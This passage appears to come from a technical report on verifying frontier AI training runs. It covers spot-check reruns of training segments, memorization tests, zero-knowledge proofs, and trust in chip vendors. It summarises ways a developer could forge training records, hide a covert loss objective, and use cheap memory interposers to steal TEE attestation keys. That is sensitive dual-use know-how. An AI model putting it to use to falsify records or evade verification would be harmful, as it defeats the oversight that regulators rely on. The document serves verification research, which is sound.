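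The prover also cannot commit to all the data in advance, because the model generates its attempts during the run. It can commit to the starting weights, the tasks, the grader, the grader's instructions and the software environment for the attempts. The measured software would then log a hash of each attempt along with its score. A verifier could later pick some of the logged attempts and have the grader score them again. Matching scores would be evidence that the developer used the declared grader, but would not show whether the grader rewarded the right things.

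To find that out, the verifier could test the grader inside a TEE, for example by submitting pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as whether they refuse a dangerous request, and seeing which scores higher. This works only if the grader is available for testing. Human graders can change their minds, and an outside company may change its model without notice. The agent in Jin and colleagues' experiments relied on such outside models. Their measured code specified which services it would contact and could confirm that it had reached the real ones, but they left the verifier to decide whether to trust those services.

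Even a sound grader does not fully determine what a model learns, because it scores only the attempts the model makes. A model might refuse dangerous requests in every training task and still comply when a user phrases one differently. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verifying how a model was trained and verifying its test results as separate goals. If the tests run in a TEE and the signed results include a hash of the weights, the verifier can confirm that the tested model is the one in the training certificate.

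## Checking the record by rerunning parts of it

Without an independent check, the log of a training run is only as trustworthy as the chips and software that wrote it. A verifier can check the log without trusting either, because another machine can repeat the training calculation. If the log gives the weights at noon, the text the model trained on next, and the weights at ten past twelve, a second machine can load the noon weights, train on the same text, and check whether it gets the later weights.

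*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of rerunning parts of a training record as a way to settle who owns a model. The company that trained the model could produce the checkpoints that led to it, which a thief with only the finished weights could not do. Rerunning the whole example run would occupy another 16,384 accelerators for 60 days, so a verifier would rerun only a random sample of it. Baker and colleagues call this partial re-execution.

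### Rerunning one segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. To check one, the two sides do the following:

1. The prover commits to its code, settings, data and checkpoints, as described earlier.
2. After the run ends, the verifier picks segments at random.
3. The prover brings each segment's two checkpoints, data and code to a checking cluster that both sides trust. The cluster compares their hashes with the commitments.
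4. The cluster loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training.
5. It compares its own final weights with the second checkpoint and reports whether they agree within a set tolerance.

As with any spot check, the verifier must not reveal its choice before the prover has committed to everything.

The checking cluster can be much smaller than the training cluster. With 1,024 accelerators, it would hold eight copies of the example model instead of 128. Each copy would process 16 shares of every batch in turn and add up the gradients, so rerunning ten minutes of the original training would take 160 minutes.

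This procedure needs no attestation from the training chips. A false result will still fail to reproduce even if the chips are old or someone has stolen their signing keys. However, a successful rerun shows only that the recorded weights follow from the recorded inputs. It gives no evidence about which chips did the work or what else they did, so an "at most" claim still needs compute accounting.

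### How many segments to rerun

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier tests $k$ of them at random, the chance of testing at least one false segment is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

The example run divides into 8,640 ten-minute segments of about 101 weight updates each. Testing 300 of them repeats 50 hours of training, or about 3.5 percent of the run. The smaller cluster would need 33 days to rerun these segments.

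| False part of the record | False segments | Chance that 300 reruns include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 864 | Over 99.99 percent |
| 1 percent | 86 | 95 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9 | 27 percent |
| One false join | 1 | 3.5 percent |

A prover that used 10^24 FLOP on something else and invented results to fill the gap would have to falsify about 3 percent of the segments. The chance that all 300 reruns would miss those segments is less than 1 in 7,000.

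The formula depends on the number of segments tested, not their length, so shorter segments take less computation to check. In the workload certificate described earlier, the software saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. Rerunning 300 segments of that length would take about a third of the computation used for the whole run. Ten-minute segments would need ten times as many checkpoints, which would take up about 41 petabytes. The prover could hash a checkpoint every ten minutes but store only every tenth one, then recreate the others on request. This works only if its training is exactly repeatable.

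### Cheap tests for every segment

Suppose the developer trains a model for six months on hidden chips. The developer then starts the declared run honestly, swaps in the hidden model's weights on day 30, and trains honestly until the end. Only one of the 8,640 segments is false, but it conceals six months of training. The verifier would have to rerun 95 percent of the segments, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding the false one.

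Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that take little compute and cover every segment. One measures how far the weights moved, because switching to another model usually moves them much farther than ordinary training does. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that a verifier can catch joined records by rerunning the few largest updates first. An honest run might also have an unusually large update, but that update would pass the rerun.

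A prover could hide the jump by inventing a series of checkpoints that move gradually from one model to the other. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested a way to detect this. They found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a piece of text $d$ and weights $W$, they measure this memorization as

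$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

The held-out text is similar text that the model did not train on. If the model trained on $d$ during a segment, $M$ should rise between that segment's two checkpoints. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the text, which takes much less compute than training.

In their main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved it every 1,000 updates. They simulated four kinds of false record.

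| False record | What they simulated | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined | A switch to a second run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of earlier text |
| Invented checkpoints | Weighted averages between an early checkpoint and the final one | The memorization test, although the loss looked normal |
| Extra data | One segment with 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent more data from GitHub | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by a rerun |
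| Missing data | Segments that left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared text | The memorization test |

The memorization test missed the extra data because the verifier cannot test text it does not know about. A prover could also keep the weight change normal by adding some text and leaving out an equal amount, but the verifier might then detect the omission.

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3 percent of the original training compute if the verifier samples 1 percent of the text in each segment. Adding 300 reruns would bring the total to just under 5 percent of the example run's compute. In published models of up to 1 billion parameters, they found that the effect grows with model size but weakens near the end of training. The example model is 400 times larger than the largest of these, so the tests would need trials at that scale.

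The tests are also not sensitive enough to check every rule. Choi and colleagues say a prover could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments undetected, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger.

### False records that pass a rerun

A forger can fake a training record that ends at the weights it wants. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack in which the forger invents checkpoints, then alters training examples until training on them moves the model from each checkpoint to the next. A verifier that reruns the training between these checkpoints will reproduce them.

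*Proof-of-Learning* addressed forgeries that take less compute than honest training, since a thief gains little by using more. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more, so Choi and colleagues set a higher standard, that no forgery should be computationally feasible. Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting could limit the compute available for forging records, which would bring the problem closer to the one *Proof-of-Learning* addressed.

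To prevent such forgeries, Choi and colleagues derive the training run's random seed from the data:

$$s = H(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_n) \,\|\, r)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples and $r$ is a short random number that the prover chooses. Public algorithms turn the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the forger changes one example to steer a particular update, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the examples. The forger would therefore have to choose every example before knowing the weights it would update. A forger could get around this with examples that push any model in the same direction, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them.

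The prover's code is another risk, because the checking cluster runs it too. The trick of copying precomputed weights out of the "data" would therefore pass a rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only code with the structure of ordinary training:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$$

The model $f$ processes a batch $X_i$, the loss $L$ scores the result, and the gradient $g_i$ goes into a simple update rule $u$. The cluster would run each part separately with only the inputs it needs, and could calculate the gradient with its own code. The update rule might be limited to 10,000 characters, which would leave little room for hidden weights.

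The loss could still hide a different objective. Suppose the files contain the weights of a hidden model, $W^*$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W - W^*\|^2$. Its gradient is $W - W^*$, so gradient descent moves the weights straight towards $W^*$, whatever the training text is. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for gradients that are too similar from one update to the next, and think the memorization test might also help. They consider this problem easier than finding every possible backdoor in a program, because the verifier only has to catch code that misbehaves on the recorded inputs.

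A prover can also inflate its declared compute with calculations that don't affect the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using a compiler and an AI model to look for unused calculations, but they think this form of inflation is the hardest to detect.

### Rounding errors and tolerance

Even an honest rerun may not reproduce the weights exactly, because chips round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs split sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. The smaller checking cluster also adds the gradients in a different order from the original cluster.

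Choi and colleagues compare the error with the distance that training moved the weights:

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints, $\hat{W}_i$ is the rerun's result, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Honest provers fail if $\epsilon$ is too low, but setting it too high lets a dishonest prover change each segment slightly in a direction of its choosing, and these changes may add up.

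The developer could instead make training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same bits. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), put the overhead at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The overhead could be much higher when individual layers span several GPUs, because those GPUs must exchange data and existing deterministic settings for these exchanges reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. For an exact comparison, the checking cluster must also reproduce the original chips' arithmetic and order of addition, which in practice probably means using the same type of chip.

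### Checking GPUs with a CPU

A checking machine could be as small as one server with a CPU TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. Since large models do not fit in the TEE's memory, AFTune divides the run by layer as well as by time. One block might cover four of the model's layers for eight updates.

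During training, the cloud company records what enters and leaves each block and sends the customer hashes of this data. The customer later chooses which blocks to check. The TEE confirms that the stored data matches the hashes, repeats each chosen block's calculations, and checks that the results match the recorded output within a tolerance. Each block's output must be the next block's input.

AFTune increased training time by 11 to 28 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters and by 18 to 36 percent for one with 8 billion, depending on block size. Checking one block in the TEE took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. As with random sampling of the example run, a change to a single step is easier to miss than widespread cheating. For the smaller model, testing 5 percent of the blocks has an estimated 99.3 percent chance of detecting a company that skipped half the updates. If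 the company instead altered 10 percent of the parameters at a single step, testing half the blocks has an estimated 50 percent chance of detecting it with the larger block size and 75 percent with smaller blocks.

The customer is more likely to detect an attack if it chooses which blocks to test based on the attack it suspects. If the company replaced 10 percent of the training examples, testing 20 percent of all blocks would detect the change only 36 percent of the time, while testing 10 percent of the blocks that receive the training text would detect it 98 percent of the time. But in AFTune the customer supplies that text and already has its hash, whereas a regulator has no independent copy of a developer's data.

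AFTune would be hard to use for the example run. One update takes about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, so a CPU running at 10^13 FLOP/s would need about 11 hours to repeat a hundredth of the model's layers for that update. If the model is 16,384 numbers wide, the values crossing one block boundary are about a terabyte per update, or nearly an exabyte over the whole run. The developer could recreate these values when asked instead of storing them, but they would have to match the original hashes exactly, so training would have to be deterministic.

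*Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes the design for private training mentioned earlier, in which a CPU TEE checks an ordinary GPU during training. The design added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the time for private training of language models. Training entirely inside the TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on the GPU. The design works with older GPUs that have no confidential mode.

That work also guards against a prover exploiting the tolerance. The TEE keeps a running total of the differences it tolerates on the steps it checks, which limits how far many small changes can move the model without detection. AFTune's tests were more reassuring about training, because the attacks on model weights needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. Checks on a finished model's answers were less reliable in bfloat16, where an attack could go undetected among the rounding errors,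 but 32-bit arithmetic solved this.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* tested rarer but larger changes, with attacks that falsified fewer than 50 updates, less than 1 percent of each language-model run. These attacks improved the model little or not at all. The result may not hold for ordinary pretraining, because the tests used private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise.

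### When the model generates its own training data

Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the prover cannot derive a seed from data that does not exist yet. This is a large gap, since the example developer used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Choi and colleagues propose that when data arrives in stages, the prover derive a new seed from each batch before training on it. The batches have to be large enough that the prover can't try different orders until one suits it. The prover might also generate many attempts and record only those that push the model the way the prover wants.

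To rule that out, the verifier has to rerun the generation as well as the training. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the log must include the random numbers the model used. A rounding difference that changes one token can change all the text after it. The verifier could avoid this by feeding the recorded text to the model and checking each token separately. Baker and colleagues also think hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model generates text.

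One proposal is that the verifier could supply a fresh random value during the run, which the software would use when choosing tokens. Text that depends on this value must have been generated after the verifier sent it. The verifier would still need to check how the developer selected its tasks. Attempts that involved a live website or a human grader may be impossible to rerun.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

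Cryptography could remove the need to use a trusted checking cluster or trust a chip vendor. The prover would write the training calculation as a set of equations and produce a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. A verifier could check the proof within seconds without seeing the values, which include the data and weights.

*zkDL* (2023) calls its method the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, and it handles models with tens of millions of parameters. The largest later systems prove a limited kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one such system needs 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one update for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the update itself takes.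 At the same ratio, proving every update of the example run would take its 16,384 accelerators 164 years.

Much of the extra computation comes from the arithmetic. Xia and colleagues explain that the proof systems work with exact whole numbers, often 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA update of a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, although the prover can process one layer at a time.

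These systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the GPU performed. The guarantee in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, holds only within a tolerance for these approximations. Proofs of training do not usually hide everything. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it.

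Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could make such proofs practical for pretraining. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results from every layer at every update. Separate devices would hash the traffic between servers, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. When an auditor picked an update, the developer would repeat it on its own GPUs and prove that randomly chosen results were correct and matched the hashes.

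The proposal is therefore another form of sampling. It applies the same detection formula to individual numbers in a large table of results instead of to ten-minute segments. If 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, checking a sample of 4,605 leaves about a 10^-20 chance of missing all the wrong ones. A change to only a few numbers would probably go undetected.

They estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by about 2 to 10 percent, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. That estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients. They say nobody has demonstrated one for even a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof that reproduces the GPU's own arithmetic, since they credit the LoRA system with proving gradients for much larger models.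 If such a proof were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, and NVLink traffic within a server. Even if the schedule holds, the first version would cover only pretraining dense models, and it would still need trustworthy devices on the network.

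## Trusting the chip vendor and resisting the hardware owner

The verifier can confirm a training record's arithmetic by rerunning it, but depends on signed reports for evidence of which chips took part and what else they ran. A report is trustworthy only if no one else has the chip's signing key and the chip measures its software accurately. The companies that make and certify the chip could undermine both conditions, and so could an owner who can open the server and attach equipment to it.

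### Who could forge a report

In the example cluster, NVIDIA designs the GPUs and a foundry (a contract chipmaker such as TSMC) manufactures them. A facility installs a private key in each chip, and a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Someone must also sign the firmware and run the service that checks attestation reports. NVIDIA controls most of these roles, so the chain of trust contains fewer independent companies than it seems to. The host CPU adds a similar chain under Intel or AMD.

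| Party | What it could forge | What might expose it | Domestic regulator and rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | False measurements from every chip of a model, using a hidden circuit | Comparing the chip with a reviewed design | A regulator can demand a domestic company's design files. A rival cannot |
| Foundry | The same, without the designer's knowledge | Dismantling chips and comparing them with the designer's files | The foundry may be foreign to both |
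| Key-provisioning facility | Reports from any chip whose key it copied | Conflicting reports from one chip | A regulator can audit the facility. A rival has to consider secret government orders |
| Certificate authority | Reports from chips that do not exist | A register of inspected chips | A regulator can punish false certificates. A rival needs its own register |
| Firmware signer | Firmware that misreports the software loaded after it | The firmware's hash, if sound code measured it first | A regulator can demand the source code. A rival can refuse unreviewed updates |
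| Attestation service | A favourable verdict on a bad report | Repeating the check | Either can run its own check |

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging spreads through a whole production run. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would struggle to arrange such a backdoor, but a government that controlled the designer or foundry might manage it. A rival state would have to take that possibility seriously.

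Keys are easier to misuse than circuits, because copying a key leaves no trace in the chip. Gloria Z notes that a forger with a copied or newly certified key doesn't need the chip. A new key certified for an invented chip is easier to catch than a copied key, because it won't be on the register if the verifier recorded every chip's public key before the run. A copied key will match the register, and a prover that controls the real chip can stop it from sending a conflicting report.

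It is unclear whether governments could obtain such copies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep root key material and that the US government could secretly compel them to hand it over, though it calls this speculative. The essay suggests the government could use a national security letter, but these letters cover certain customer records and probably not signing keys, so the government would probably need another legal power. Still, a foreign verifier could not tell from attestation reports whether the government had a copy, because a copied key produces valid signatures.

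An honest vendor can also make mistakes. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Attackers could therefore load malicious microcode without AMD's approval on a machine using SEV-SNP. Outsiders may take a long time to find such mistakes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The lack of a known backdoor is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

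The attestation service is the easiest party to do without, because a verifier can check the original report with its own software. The verifier still needs the vendor's certificates and an up-to-date list of revoked keys. The Ritual employee's essay criticizes Microsoft's cloud for asking customers to trust the result from a proprietary service. A domestic regulator might accept such a result for a rented cluster, but a rival state should insist on the original reports.

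### Reading a server's memory for under $1,000

A confidential VM's memory sits on modules that plug into the server's motherboard. The CPU encrypts everything it sends to them, but someone with physical access can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use interposers. Another attack, published in 2026, doesn't need one.

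| Attack | Products affected | Stated equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A signing key that could forge SGX reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which on Intel can expose attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that could forge SGX and TDX reports, and keys from programs in AMD's confidential VMs |
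| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | No interposer | Forged reports, and a confidential VM running in debug mode |

TEE.fail matters most for a training cluster, because it targets TDX and SEV-SNP, the CPU technologies that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The researchers extracted a key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. According to the Ritual employee's essay, they then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with Intel's highest trust status.

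The essay estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack. The difference matters to a cloud company worried about an intruder, but an owner would have all 60 days of the example run to carry it out.

Unmitigated Risk says that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD processors. In their summary, Chuang and colleagues say that on AMD they took signing keys from encryption software running inside a confidential VM, not the processor's own attestation key. Stealing a VM's signing key could still be enough to falsify a training record. In the workload-certificate procedure described earlier, each confidential VM creates its own signing key, and an owner who stole the coordinating VM's key could sign a false log.

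*Fabricked* (2026) describes an attack through the server's boot firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted. The firmware can change how the processor routes data internally and so corrupt the table that protects a confidential VM's memory, without SEV-SNP's own checks detecting it. The study outlines two mitigations, so this flaw may be easier to fix than the weakness in memory encryption.

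### What happened to GPU attestation

None of these attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The GPUs used for training also keep their main memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply plug in an interposer. But Chuang and colleagues showed that forging the CPU's report can make a genuine GPU report misleading. They took an NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as their own. In one demonstration, they ran an interface to a language model that had no TEE protection but still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

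A register of GPUs would catch a report borrowed from a stranger's computer, but a dishonest developer that had stolen the CPU's key could still cheat using its own registered GPUs. The GPUs' reports would correctly describe their firmware and confidential mode but would not cover the training program. That measurement comes from the CPU's side, so the developer could use the stolen key to claim it was running the approved program while giving the GPUs different work.

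Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, not the Vera CPU in NVIDIA's newest racks. Their results therefore do not show that Vera has the same weakness, but the lack of testing does not make Vera a safer basis for a treaty.

### The vendors' replies

Intel said its memory encryption was not designed to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, a catalogue number for a known vulnerability. Its later statement on TEE.fail did not change that position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also called physical attacks out of scope and said it planned no mitigations.

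The three interposer attacks exploit encryption that always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot fix the encryption in current CPUs. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory access. That mode doesn't address TEE.fail's main method, which only reads the encrypted traffic.

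The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for many cloud customers, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if customers learned that its staff had installed an interposer. The exclusion is harder to defend when companies advertise TEEs as protection from whoever owns the server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes a security specialist named Moore, who says he was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The article also describes the assurances of more than a dozen organizations about TEEs as confusing, misleading or false. A regulator should therefore read the vendor's exclusions before relying on a developer's description of its own hardware.

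### Why one stolen key matters more to a verifier

If an attacker steals a server's signing key, a cloud customer can lose any secrets it sends to a machine that presents a forged attestation report. The customer can limit this risk by sending secrets only to machines in a particular cloud company's buildings. Secrets on uncompromised machines remain safe.

A stolen key does more harm to a verifier, because the verifier uses the signature as evidence of what happened. Anyone who has the key can sign as many false records as they like. If the verifier accepts signatures from any genuine processor, the key can come from a processor outside the declared cluster. A register limits the damage by requiring each server to use its own key, but a developer may be able to cheat with only a small part of the cluster.

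The roughly 490 accelerators that could reach MIRI's proposed limit in 60 days would occupy only 62 servers. At 15 minutes per server, extracting all 62 keys would take about 15.5 hours, not counting preparation. The owner could forge reports for those servers and run the rest of the cluster about 3 percent faster.

Ansari argues that physical attacks on individual chips do not scale, even for a state, because editing or probing thousands of chips would cost too much. That argument is persuasive for attacks that require a laboratory to cut open each chip, but much weaker for a memory attack that uses cheap equipment and takes minutes.

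Verification has one advantage over secrecy, because other evidence can expose a lie. The Ritual employee's essay notes that if several operators run the same job, one honest operator can reveal that another has reported a false result. But giving several operators the same secret makes a leak more likely, since any one of them could reveal it. A verifier can also expose a false claim by rerunning parts of the training record.

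### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Political distrust can make a chip unacceptable even if nobody has shown that it is unsafe. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

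NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post and argued against adding kill switches because attackers could exploit them.

Neither the accusation nor the denial shows whether the H20 had a backdoor. Attestation could not settle the dispute either, because NVIDIA supplies the keys and firmware behind the reports. The features that make verification possible may even increase suspicion. For example, location checks based on signed replies may look like useful evidence to a regulator but like tracking to a foreign buyer.

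Ansari describes a related objection to hardware that enforces rules remotely. Countries that import chips may resist giving the countries that produce them control over critical infrastructure. A report that only describes the software is less intrusive than a remote off switch, but a buyer that suspects hidden functions may not believe that the chip only reports.

### Remedies and their limits

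No single remedy deals with dishonest vendors, hidden circuits and owners who steal keys.

| Remedy | Keys copied or invented by a vendor | Hidden circuits | Key theft by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded or sealed enclosures | No | No | Yes, if the barrier holds |
| Revocation | After discovery | No | After discovery |
| Keys from several parties | Yes, unless they collude | No | Little help if all the keys are in one chip |
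| Physically unclonable functions | Help against copying | No | Only if the key stays inside protected circuits |
| Open roots of trust | Help reviewers find flaws | Help, if the chip matches the design | Depends on the design |
| Destructive inspection | No | Yes, if inspectors can recognise the change | No |

**Guards and sealed enclosures.** For existing servers, the most direct remedy is to keep the prover away from the hardware, or at least to record every visit. Some blockchain networks similarly restrict who can run a machine. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had such restrictions or added them afterwards, and none said it would continue to admit anyone with a valid attestation report.

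Some newer systems add evidence about who has custody of a machine. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator would sign a statement that it controls a particular server. According to the essay, Intel has published the specification but not yet the tools, and AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent. The endorsement could help a regulator when the developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, but a developer that owns the cluster would be vouching for itself.

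Location checks are also possible without a vendor's key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used 169 internet measurement probes to place a B200 server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rule out all 11 decoy locations. Such a check could expose a server in the wrong country, but it would not show whether somebody in the right building had opened the server.

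A sealed enclosure would have to hold the memory modules as well as the processors. Ansari describes a proposed design that erases secrets when it detects an intrusion and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Repairs would also need supervision, because a technician replacing a faulty memory module needs the same access an attacker would.

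Ansari suggests aiming for evidence of tampering instead of perfect resistance to it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in nuclear inspections. This is more realistic, but the evidence has to come from the enclosure. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack can leave no trace, so an inspector who examined only the server afterwards might find nothing wrong.

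A vendor can revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft. In the model-protection system that Help Net Security describes, a key server checks for revocation before releasing a secret. Revocation prevents misuse only after somebody discovers the theft. TEE.fail extracted its key from a machine that still had fully trusted status.

Revocation is more complicated for old records. If the verifier rejects everything the revoked key signed, an honest developer could lose its evidence for a whole run. If the verifier accepts records that seem to predate the theft, it needs proof of their date, such as hashes it collected during training. A dishonest developer might also disown a genuine record of a forbidden run by claiming that somebody stole its key. The parties should therefore agree before the run starts on how to treat old records.

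A vendor, or a government directing it, could also abuse the power to revoke keys by invalidating a rival's uncompromised chips or refusing to revoke keys that it was misusing. A treaty could let each side keep its own list of rejected keys, with a procedure for resolving disagreements.

A chip could carry one key certified by its vendor and another certified by the verifier or a neutral body. A report would count only if it were signed with both keys, so the vendor could not forge reports alone. Gloria Z sees this as a way to spread trust across several parties. But someone would have to install the extra key without exposing it, and an owner might extract both keys if they were in the same vulnerable processor. A hidden circuit could also supply a false measurement, which the chip would then sign with both keys.

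A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny, random differences between chips. The chip can recreate the key whenever it needs to sign, so the factory doesn't have to choose and install one, and the vendor has less opportunity to keep a list of keys. The verifier still has to record the matching public key from the real chip, or somebody could register a different key.

A PUF alone would not prevent an attack like TEE.fail. If software copied the recreated key into the server's ordinary memory, an interposer could still expose it. To prevent this, the chip would have to keep the key and the signing process inside dedicated circuits. The Ritual employee's essay describes a four-year programme to build such a signer.

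**Open roots of trust.** OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that handles its identity and secure boot. Anyone can check the designs for flaws, including reviewers from rival countries. According to Gloria Z, some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. AI chips could use a similar block, which would be much easier to review than an entire GPU.

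Baker and colleagues call for well-vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering. An open design does not show what the foundry manufactured, however, and they describe checking a scanned chip layout against its published design as an open research problem. Even if the security block were perfect, a hidden circuit elsewhere might feed it false measurements.

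**Destructive inspection.** Inspectors could choose chips at random, remove their layers and compare the circuits with the design. If every chip had a backdoor, one successful inspection would find it. If only 1 percent had it, inspectors would have to inspect about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. This would destroy nearly 2 percent of the accelerators in the example cluster. The host CPUs would need a separate sample.

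Inspecting an altered chip helps only if inspectors can recognise the alteration. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that someone could sabotage a circuit without adding visible components or wiring, by changing the doping in parts of the silicon (the added elements that control how it conducts electricity). Other researchers later detected such changes with electron microscopes, but doing this reliably across a modern GPU would be a much larger task. Inspection also would not reveal whether a vendor had kept copies of the keys.

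Ansari cites a proposed auditing scale whose highest level includes destructive tests and short-notice inspections. The scale's proposers say this level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The Ritual employee's essay mentions non-destructive inspection, which would let the owner keep the chips, but presents it as part of a multi-year research programme.

### Can rivals trust the same chip?

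One view is that rival states should not plan on sharing trusted processors in the near term. Each would have to trust the design, the factory, the keys and every later software update, and would expect the other to spend heavily on finding a weakness. For nuclear inspections, researchers have tried for decades to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust, with little success beyond very simple devices. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their traffic-recording system to work without processors that both sides trust.

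Gloria Z is more optimistic. She argues that components shared by parties that distrust one another tend to become public, as encryption methods and the Linux kernel have. Chip designs could also become open, and factories more transparent. The market for private AI services could pay for some of this work, and with each improvement a verifier would have to accept fewer claims on trust.

Commercial demand is likely to encourage open software, reproducible builds and better attestation, because customers benefit from them. Customers have less reason to pay for chips that resist their own vendor or a government that owns the building. Gloria Z acknowledges that protection against such extreme adversaries offers companies little extra benefit. She also regards reliance on vendors to create and certify keys as the biggest unanswered question.

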